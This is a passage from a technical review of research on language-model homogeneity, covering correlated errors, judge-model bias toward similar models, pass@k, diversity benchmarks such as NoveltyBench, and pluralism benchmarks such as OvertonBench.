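Looking only at joint errors throws away most of the data when models are accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

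The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ assumes that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and every question has $m$ options, then

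$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 72 questions, exactly one is right on 16, and both are wrong on 12. On eight of those 12 they choose the same wrong option. They agree on 80 questions in total, so

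$$c_{\text{exp}}=0.8\times 0.8+\frac{0.2\times 0.2}{3}\approx 0.653,\qquad \kappa_p=\frac{0.80-0.653}{1-0.653}\approx 0.42$$

An older measure, error consistency, would count all 12 joint failures as agreement, even if the models never chose the same wrong option. CAPA can also use the probabilities a model gives to each option, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training may play a role, though the researchers call their analysis of causes preliminary.

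Outside the benchmark, the measure also predicted how much a larger model improved when it trained on a smaller model's labels. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but controlling for the gap in accuracy weakened it to −0.35.

### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

Neither study's baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others. In the example above, suppose that both models always get two-thirds of the questions right because they are easy, and that each model independently has a 40% chance of getting each remaining question right. Each model still scores 80%, and we expect both to be right on 72 questions and both to be wrong on 12, as in the example. If the models then choose among the wrong options at random, CAPA is 0.31, even though knowing one model's answer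 doesn't help predict the other's once we know the question.

The shared wrong options could have a similar explanation. If one wrong option on each hard question is tempting enough to attract 80% of the errors, and the other two attract 10% each, two independent models match on

$$0.8^2+0.1^2+0.1^2=66\%$$

of their joint errors. That is about eight out of 12, so the whole of the 0.42 could come from the questions.

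Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this on real data. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study of correlated errors, so this is partly a researcher revising his own earlier baseline. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is correct on item } i)=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

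Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ sets how easy or hard the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ converts the result to a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item so that the baseline could also account for tempting wrong answers. They then checked whether different models' deviations from these predictions were correlated.

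On both leaderboards, the correlations fell sharply once the baseline included question difficulty, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Taken alone, this would mean that most of the apparent monoculture comes from differences in that difficulty.

But the difficulty estimates come from the models themselves, so if every model learned the same false claim from the same web pages, the method would treat the false option as tempting and find no excess agreement. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues showed this problem with 40 random forests, a standard type of prediction program, trained to guess from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Analysed alone, the forests looked uncorrelated despite their common design. Their correlation appeared when the researchers added other kinds of program, including 25 artificial ones whose successes were random. OpenAI's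 models on HELM also looked independent until the researchers added models from other developers.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. A finding of no excess agreement therefore means little unless the researchers can justify what they let the baseline account for.

They conclude that the HELM data can't settle whether the models are independent. They are more confident about the Hugging Face data, where a version of the method with two kinds of ability split the models into two clusters. The clusters matched developers and model families better than they matched subject areas, so some of the agreement there seems to come from how people built the models.

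Goel and colleagues had found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why similarity rises with accuracy. This is compatible with the newer result, which is about the overall amount of agreement. Human answers to the same questions would help more than another statistical adjustment, because they would show which of the models' wrong answers people also tend to choose.

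### Shared errors in hiring and other predictions

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. That figure overstates the harm because it includes applicants any sensible recruiter would reject.

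*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) is broader, with 50 models, six prediction tasks and four variations of the prompt. It found that models are similar but rarely all fail the same person, and that changing the prompt adds some variety even within one model. The simulated hiring market may look worse partly because every firm in it rejects three-quarters of the applicants. Current models seem to fall somewhere between a complete monoculture and a healthy spread of independent judgments.

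### From shared errors to similar slogans

Agreement on closed questions need not predict similarity on open-ended ones. A multiple-choice test supplies the options, and models' answers differ mainly because of what they know and which misconceptions they have. Comparing time to a river involves no misconception, so two models could both do it by default even if they have different gaps in their knowledge. Models with the same gaps could also have learned different habits of style during post-training.

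Tülu 3 may be an example of this, since its Infinity-Chat replies were more similar to those of a version of GPT-4o than to those of the Llama assistant built on the same base model. In the leaderboard data, models built on the same base tend to share more errors.

The obvious test is to check, for models that appear in both kinds of data, whether the pairs with the most similar errors also give the most similar open-ended replies. Neither study of shared errors did this. Goel and colleagues limited themselves to multiple choice because methods for comparing free text are still unsettled, and Jo and colleagues say it is unclear what a suitable baseline for free text would be. Item-level records make it easy to monitor whether models fail together, and Kim and colleagues reasonably ask that leaderboards track this, but finding out whether models give similar open-ended replies still requires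 collecting those replies.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Some benchmarks let a model try each problem several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, then over $N$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr]$$

In practice nobody knows $p_i$. Researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ that succeed and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes a success:

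$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With three successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@2 is $1-21/45\approx 0.53$. Putting 3/10 into the first formula gives 0.51, and this shortcut underestimates pass@2 on average.

Unlike a plain accuracy score, pass@k can fall when a model narrows. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time before training. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

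| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 54% |
| 2 | 51% | 59% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

Training nearly doubled the model's score when it had one attempt at each problem, but with ten attempts it lost almost four problems in ten. The trained model became reliable on some problems by no longer producing the approaches that had occasionally worked on the rest. This is one reason variety matters even when answers are either right or wrong. Klypa and Cherednichenko included three sets of maths problems in their evaluation to test whether more varied output helps a model find correct solutions.

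However, a high pass@k doesn't always mean that a model has several good approaches. If the answer to a maths problem is a whole number from 1 to 100, a model that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. A base model that overtakes its post-trained version at large $k$ may be making lucky guesses or reaching the right number through bad reasoning. Ruling this out requires checking the working as well as the answer, especially when the answers are short numbers.

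The same idea applies across model families. If two families each reliably solve 60 of 100 problems, together they solve between 60 and 100, depending on how many of their failures overlap. If their failures were independent, the expected total would be 84. Anyone with a record of which model solved which problem can calculate the total without running new prompts.

For open-ended requests, though, pass@k can't detect lost diversity any better than accuracy can. If every sensible metaphor passes, ten river metaphors score the same as ten different metaphors, because pass@k only measures whether at least one answer passes.

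### Judges that favour similar models

Where no answer key exists, benchmarks often use a judge model, which marks wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right. Both are right on 55, and on ten others they choose the same wrong answer. If the judge's answers serve as the key, the weaker model scores 65 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation throughout the HELM data for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company.

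Goel and colleagues found the same tendency when judges marked free-text answers. Nine judges decided whether 39 models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions were correct, without seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. A developer who uses a judge's scores to choose between versions of a model could therefore favour the version that most resembles the judge.

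### Twenty-five people per reply

Judges' ratings can also be compared with people's, and the Infinity-Chat study collected unusually detailed human ratings for this purpose. Jiang and colleagues took 15 replies to each of 50 prompts from the dataset and had 25 people rate every reply from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They also took ten pairs of replies to each of 50 prompts and asked 25 people which reply in each pair was better and how strongly they preferred it, for a total of 12,500 preferences. Datasets used to train reward models often have about three annotators per item, too few to distinguish a mediocre reply from one that half the readers love and half dislike.

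People disagreed a great deal, particularly about pairs. For some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly over all the possible responses.

The researchers compared the average human rating with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judge models. The language models' scores were based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. The judges, which included GPT-4o, rated replies once for overall quality and once for being helpful, harmless and honest.

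All three kinds of score matched human ratings less well on replies that people rated as similarly good and on replies that people disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the systems that produce these scores are poorly calibrated to such cases. They worry that if a reward model gives different scores to equally good replies, a new model trained on those scores will learn to favor one of them for no good reason.

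### How selecting similar replies lowers a correlation

The first of these findings may have a simpler explanation, which statisticians call range restriction. A correlation measures how well one set of scores follows differences in another, so it falls when those differences are small, even if the scores are as accurate as before. For example, height predicts basketball performance quite well among all adults but much less well among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall.

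If $r$ is the correlation in the full set and $u$ is the spread of human ratings in the subset divided by their spread in the full set, a judge whose errors stay the same size has a correlation in the subset of

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r=0.60$ and half the original spread, $r'$ is 0.35.

Jiang and colleagues selected similar replies with Tukey's fences, a rule for removing outliers. It drops every value more than $k$ times the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) below the 25th percentile or above the 75th. They varied $k$ from 3.0 to 0.5. The following table applies the rule to hypothetical data rather than theirs, assuming that average ratings follow a bell curve and that the judge is equally accurate on every reply.

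| $k$ | Replies kept | Spread of human ratings, relative to full set | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | nearly 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.69 | 0.46 |

So the correlation would have to fall from 0.60 to below 0.46 to be a sign that the judge has special trouble with similar replies. Real ratings may also include a few very bad replies that any judge can spot, and removing those would lower the correlation further than if the ratings followed a bell curve.

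The subsets with high disagreement also have a narrower range of average ratings, because the most disputed replies average near the middle of the scale. If 25 ratings are spread evenly over the five grades, their average is exactly 3, while a reply that averages 4.8 must have received mostly fives. The averages of disputed replies are also less precise. When individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.3, compared with 0.1 when the standard deviation is 0.5. The smallest subset, the most disputed 2% of 750 replies, has only 15 members, and a correlation of 0.30 among 15 items has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.70.

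For pairs of replies, the researchers defined disagreement as

$$1-\frac{\max(C_1,C_2)+0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ count the people who prefer each reply and $C_{\text{tie}}$ counts those who see no difference. If all 25 people call the replies equally good, this gives 0.5, the highest possible value, which is also what an even split between the two replies gives. The measure can't distinguish a bitter dispute from perfect agreement that the replies are equal, so the two kinds of subset probably overlap.

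The paper's main text reports no correction for range restriction. It reports that other ways of choosing the subsets gave consistent results, but any rule that picks replies with similar ratings narrows the range of ratings. A better check would compare the size of a judge's errors on similar and dissimilar replies, or compare the observed correlations with those of a simulated judge whose errors stay constant.

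The researchers' practical worry still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on judges being worse at comparing replies of similar quality. Suppose that average human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 and a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives the correlation of 0.60 used above. Two replies that people like equally would then typically get scores about 0.9 apart, so training on that reward would favour one of them.

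## Tests that count distinct answers

A test can detect repeated metaphors if it collects several answers to the same prompt and counts how many differ in a way that matters to a user. Few tests do this. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two machine learning conferences and found that over 90% evaluated models on a single answer per prompt. The paper's own benchmark, also called NoveltyBench, collects ten.

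### Prompts and equivalence labels

The researchers wrote 100 of NoveltyBench's 1,100 prompts themselves, in four categories:

- random choices, such as rolling a make-believe 20-sided die
- questions with many correct answers, such as naming a capital city in Africa
- creative writing, such as telling a riddle
- opinions, such as the best car to get in 2023.

The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a set of conversation logs that Infinity-Chat also uses. GPT-4o selected prompts that allow different answers, and its choices matched human labels for 85 of 100 sampled prompts.

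NoveltyBench counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories that differ only in their characters' names count as the same answer. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by this rule, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to recognize equivalent pairs, and tested it on the other 100.

This classifier had an AUC of 0.81, which means it ranked a random equivalent pair above a random non-equivalent pair 81% of the time. It did better than word-overlap measures such as BLEU. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix.

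### The distinct and utility scores

Software groups a model's answers one at a time. It compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group and puts it in the first group where the classifier finds a match. If there is no match, the answer starts a new group. With $c_i$ as the group of answer $i$, the distinct score is the number of groups among $k$ answers:

$$\text{distinct}_k=\bigl|\{c_1,\dots,c_k\}\bigr|$$

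This score gives nonsense as much credit as a good idea, so the benchmark also has a utility score. It imagines a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability $p$:

$$\text{utility}_k=\frac{n_1u_1+p\,n_2u_2+\dots+p^{k-1}n_ku_k}{1+p+\dots+p^{k-1}}$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier answer. A reward model estimates $u_i$, the answer's quality from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.8.

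Suppose a model answers the time prompt ten times with river, river, thief, river, river, weaver, river, thief, river and river. The distinct score is 3. The new ideas come in positions 1, 3 and 6, and if their quality is 8, 7 and 9, the utility is

$$\frac{8+0.8^2\times 7+0.8^5\times 9}{1+0.8+\dots+0.8^9}\approx 3.5$$

If the weaver had come second and the thief third, the same ten answers would have scored 4.4. This kind of luck should mostly average out over 1,100 prompts.

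The utility score strongly rewards variety. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2, while one that gives ten different answers with a quality of 4 scores 4.0. Like Shypula and colleagues' effective diversity measure, the score suits someone who wants many candidates more than someone who asks once.

### How grouping errors affect the count

Classifier errors can raise the count when answers are equivalent and lower it when they are different. If the classifier is wrong about one pair in five, at random, ten equivalent answers would average about 2.0 groups instead of 1. Ten different answers would average about 5.5 groups instead of 10, because an answer starts a new group only if the classifier finds no match in any existing group.

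Zhang and colleagues report average scores for models from 1.76 to 6.74, slightly beyond both of these limits, so the real errors can't be quite so frequent and random. But such errors pull scores towards the middle, so the true differences between models are probably larger than the published ones.

### Scores for models and people

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models at temperature 1. A selection:

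| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but its low utility suggests that many of them were poor. The smallest Gemma model had the highest utility of all 20 models, so if the reward model's scores are reliable, incoherence doesn't fully explain why small models' answers vary more. Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers, though GPT-4o's were slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini's.

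All 20 distinct scores on NoveltyBench's leaderboard are exactly 1.00 higher than in the paper, while the utility scores are identical. The paper's figures are probably correct, because a December 2025 re-run of the benchmark in Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of evaluations, gave GPT-4o mini a distinct score of 2.62, close to the paper's 2.65. The model's utility score was 3.55 in the re-run and 3.11 in the paper, probably because the re-run used a different reward model, so utility scores from different set-ups aren't directly comparable.

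For a human comparison, eight of the researchers answered each of the 100 prompts they had written. The paper shows the human average only as a line in a chart, but it prints answers to four prompts, which give an idea of the difference:

| Prompt | Different answers among five from GPT-4o | Different answers among eight from people |
|---|---|---|
| A name for a dappled-gray filly | 3 | 8 |
| A winner of the Fields Medal | 2 | 7 |
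| A roll of a 20-sided die | 4 | 7 |
| The best car to get in 2023 | 1 | 8 |

GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. For the filly, it suggested variations on Silver Mist and Luna, while the people suggested names including Oolong, Teazle and Greg. The sample sizes differ, but five answers drawn at random from the people's eight would still include 4.6 to 5 different answers on average, depending on the prompt.

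Zhang and colleagues expect the eight people's answers to understate human variety, since all eight work or study at one institution. However, people building a test of variety may also avoid obvious answers, which would make the answers overstate it.

Three models came close to the human level when the researchers repeatedly asked for a different answer and kept the earlier answers in the conversation. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to strive for novel answers helped only a little. Asking again helps one person who wants several ideas, but it doesn't add variety across the answers that many people get when each asks only once.

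### Scores from 2026

The leaderboard still listed only the original 20 models in August 2025. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports more recent scores. Xu and Zhang gave models the 100 hand-written prompts and made them reason in one of 15 languages before answering in English. Their scores give the number of groups as a percentage of the number of answers.

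| Model | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in other languages, average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 28.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 26.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 35.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 38.3% | 46.0% |

With 15 answers per prompt, 28.6% is about 4.3 groups. That percentage can't be compared with a distinct score out of ten, because a model with only five possible answers could reach 50% with ten samples but no more than 33% with 15. Xu and Zhang also used a temperature of 0.6, which reduces variety.

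Changing the language did little harm to quality on average, as scored by a judge model, but reasoning in Hebrew lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 95.8 to 89.2 out of 100. All four models are fairly small and open-weight, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems of 2026.

### When answers should be the same

Users don't always want variety. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be better for a model to recommend the same car every time.

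Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that a test has to specify, for each kind of task, which differences matter. They distinguish eight kinds:

| Task | Example | What should differ between answers |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The country |
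| Random choice | The roll of a die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method, but not the result |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements such as plot, genre or tone |
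| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view or perspective |

NoveltyBench and Infinity-Chat cover only prompts where variety is welcome. A developer who used them to evaluate a new training method could therefore miss that the method also makes a model less consistent about facts.

Jain and colleagues found this problem with methods for increasing variety. They collected five answers to each of 344 prompts from five models. When they raised the temperature or simply asked for different answers, models gave an average of about two different answers to questions with one correct answer, so at least one had to be wrong. When the instruction specified the kind of difference that suited the task, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave only one answer to these questions.

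On maths problems, general requests for variety didn't produce different methods, but asking for a different strategy produced two or three. Specific instructions also increased variety more than general ones on open-ended tasks.

How much quality seemed to decline also depended on the measures used. GPT-4o's more varied answers looked much worse when vocabulary was the measure of variety and a reward model scored quality, but the loss was negligible with task-specific measures of both. This could be partly because the task-specific quality scale has only five points, and GPT-4o's scores lay between 4 ("good") and 5 ("very good"), where a small decline is hard to detect.

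### Whether automatic measures match human judgments

To check their approach, Jain and colleagues showed 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers to 22 people. Half judged whether a user would see a meaningful difference, and the other half judged the pairs using the definition for the task. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so the taxonomy seems to describe distinctions that people already make.

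The researchers then compared automatic measures with the verdicts of the people who had no special definition:

| Measure | All 105 pairs | Many correct answers (15 pairs) | Creative writing (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Judge models that know the task type | 0.90 to 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.87 |

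The NoveltyBench classifier did worst on questions such as naming one Spanish-speaking country, which NoveltyBench itself includes. With 15 pairs, the 95% interval around 0.13 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.6, so the classifier may be better than this result suggests. Its distinct scores on such questions still need checking, which is easy to do by reading the answers.

The judge models had an advantage because the researchers told them the correct task type. Commercial models identify the type correctly about 85% of the time, and open-weight models only about half the time. On creative writing, where people agreed least, embedding distance matched human verdicts better than two of the three judges did. The evidence for task-aware judges is therefore weaker for creative writing than for tasks where the differences between answers are easier to define.

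An older way to test a diversity measure, without needing a judgment for every pair, is to vary something known to affect diversity and check whether the score changes accordingly. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) uses this method. For example, one group of crowd workers could write texts with similar content and another could write texts with varied content. A good measure should give the second group's texts a higher score.

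They found that people estimated diversity of content much better than automatic measures did, and that changing sampling settings such as temperature mostly affects a text's form, not its meaning. A measure that rises with temperature may therefore reflect only changes in wording.

Language models have since become good enough to use for rating diversity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that, on short texts about everyday situations, its model-based ratings agreed with expert annotators 80.6% of the time.

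Su and colleagues applied a similar idea to embeddings. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, changed one property at a time, such as the number of topics, and checked whether each of 21 measures put the sets in the right order. The best measure, Graph Entropy, had an average correlation of 0.88 with the correct order. None responded to only one of variety, balance and disparity, so a change in any score could have several causes.

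The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance, the counterpart of the usual similarity averages, did poorly on balance with one embedding model and well with another. The tests used large sets of single sentences, which are very different from ten chatbot replies to one prompt, so the ranking of the measures may not carry over.

Counting groups avoids some of these problems, but it ignores how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. Nine answers about rivers and one about a thief get a distinct score of 2, and so do five of each. A benchmark could show the difference by also reporting the effective number of answers, which is 1.4 for the first set and 2 for the second.

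### Two varied models with the same list

All of these scores describe one model at a time. Suppose that models A and B come from different families and that each draws evenly on a list of ten metaphors about time. The average number of different metaphors in ten answers from either model is

$$10\times\left(1-0.9^{10}\right)\approx 6.5$$

This would beat 19 of the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Both models would get the same score whether their lists were identical or had nothing in common.

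Grouping the two models' answers together would reveal the overlap, but the pooled count needs the right reference. Twenty answers contain more metaphors than ten even when they all come from one list, so the comparison should be with twenty answers from a single model:

| Lists of A and B | Ten answers from either model | Twenty from one model | Ten from each, pooled | Gain from using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
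| Identical | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Five metaphors in common | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| None in common | 6.5 | 8.8 | 13.0 | 4.2 |

If A and B draw from identical lists, pooling their answers raises the count from 6.5 to 8.8, but so would asking A ten more times. If one model is more varied than the other, the pooled count should be compared with the count from twenty answers by the more varied one. Otherwise, B could seem to add new ideas to A's just because it repeats itself less.

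The classifier would also have to ignore differences in style between models. If it treated a cheerful description of a river and a solemn one as different ideas, two models with the same list of ideas would appear to complement each other. Comparing the classifier's labels with human labels on a sample of pairs of answers from different model families would show how often it makes this mistake.

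Jain and colleagues study only how similar a single model's answers are to each other, and suggest that reducing this similarity may also make different models less alike. This is partly right, because varied answers match less often, but two models that each give varied answers can still draw them from the same list.

Some studies have done parts of the pooled test. Xu and Zhang pooled answers that the same model gave when reasoning in different languages. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted metaphors from 15 models by three developers into shared ideas, and Parikh counted 52 different replies to "Pick a word" from 44 models. Neither count was designed to measure what a second family adds, which requires a comparison with an equally large set of answers from one model. NoveltyBench reports scores separately for each model.

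NoveltyBench's human baseline counts the distinct answers across eight people, with one answer from each. An equivalent baseline for language models would take one answer from each of eight models, preferably from eight families. Comparing the eight people with eight answers from GPT-4o shows how much variety a user loses by asking one model instead of a group of people, but not how much the user could regain by asking several models.

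## Tests of whether a range of viewpoints is represented

If a model gives ten distinct arguments for banning cars from a city centre and none against, it scores well on a count of distinct answers but leaves out the views of residents who oppose the ban. To detect this omission, a test needs evidence of what people think and a rule for how a model's answers should reflect it.

### Three senses of pluralism

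Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three such rules:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers, usually in one response that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means faithfully reflecting a particular perspective on request, such as a culture, a political philosophy or a value.
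- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a specified population does.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between three kinds of pluralism with a hypothetical question about car-free streets. Half the population wants many more of them, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current access for cars. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe all three positions in one answer. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, would argue consistently from that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model could give just one position per answer, but over many answers the three positions would appear 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

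Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice, steerable pluralism for customization, and distributional pluralism for simulating survey respondents. They cite evidence that standard post-training may reduce distributional pluralism.

### Three kinds of benchmark

Most benchmarks have a single objective to maximize. Sorensen and colleagues propose three alternatives.

A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each objective. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, and another scores 0.8 for both. Neither is better on every objective, and a single average would hide this trade-off. A trade-off steerable benchmark rewards a model for changing how it balances objectives on request, for instance by being more cautious for one user than another.

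A jury-pluralistic benchmark models different people's ratings instead of averaging them, which can hide disagreement. For example, an answer that everyone rates 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half rate 1 and half rate 5, although people disagree only about the second.

A multi-objective or jury-pluralistic test can still miss repetition if it grades one answer at a time, as correctness scores do.

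### How OvertonBench measures coverage

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, the most developed test of Overton pluralism. The benchmark is built from a survey of 1,208 people in the United States. The sample matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and was politically representative. Of the 60 questions, 15 are about political controversies such as gun control, and 45 are about subjects such as work, religion and family.

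Each participant answered three questions. For each, they wrote a short statement of their own view and then read answers from eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" They also marked whether they agreed, disagreed or were neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

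Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as a viewpoint. This avoids having an embedding or a judge model decide which opinions are the same. A model covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give its answer an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). With $W(x)$ as the set of viewpoints on question $x$, and $M(x)$ as model $M$'s answer,

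$$\text{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y\in W(x)}\mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\}$$

The sum is the number of viewpoints covered. The OvertonScore averages coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to its group's size.

The gun control question produced six viewpoints. If an answer represented only the people who want stricter laws (61% of participants) and those with one mixed position (5%), its coverage would be 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage would be about 0.66.

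### What the models scored

The scores below include an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, except in the last two rows, which are reference points.

| | OvertonScore | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
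| One viewpoint per question (the largest, in the weighted column) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Viewpoints covered by at least one of the eight models | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On the unweighted score, only Gemma differed significantly from the average. The models' ranking also depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the other 45.

Seven of the eight models did worse on the weighted score than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier. People in the majority may also feel only partly represented by an answer that gives space to other views. If so, the maximum score of 1.0 may be impossible to reach, since everyone might give 3 out of 5 to an answer that devoted a sixth of its length to each of six views.

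### Groups of one person

The unweighted score has a problem that becomes clear in the paper's results for individual questions:

| Question | Viewpoints | Model | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia as an ally | 8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Russia as an ally | 8 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Gay conversion | 13 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 0.82 |

About 60 people answered each question. On Russia, Claude's answer covered four viewpoints held by a total of 7% of the participants, or four people, so each viewpoint belonged to one person. On gay conversion, its answer covered two viewpoints held by a total of 82%. That leaves about 11 people for the other 11 viewpoints, or about one each.

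The paper calls very small groups rare, but they make up at least half the groups on these two questions. A person whose votes matched nobody else's may hold an unusual view or may have voted carelessly. In the unweighted score, their single rating counts as much as the average of 40 others. The weighted score is therefore safer, though it gives little credit for covering real minority views. Requiring a minimum group size would be another solution.

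### Viewpoints that every model leaves out

Pooling all eight models' answers raises coverage from about 0.4 to 0.69 (bottom row of the scores), so different models make different people feel represented, though eight answers from one model might also cover more than a single answer does.

The remaining 31% of viewpoints got no adequate answer from any of the eight models. If each model had missed viewpoints independently at its observed rate, all eight would have missed only about 2% of all viewpoints, so the models' omissions overlap heavily.

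This could happen even if the models are not especially similar. Some views may be hard for any answer to represent, just as some questions in studies of shared errors are hard for every model, and some participants probably rate every answer low. Comparison with answers written by people would show which viewpoints any single answer tends to miss.

### How well a model can replace the participants

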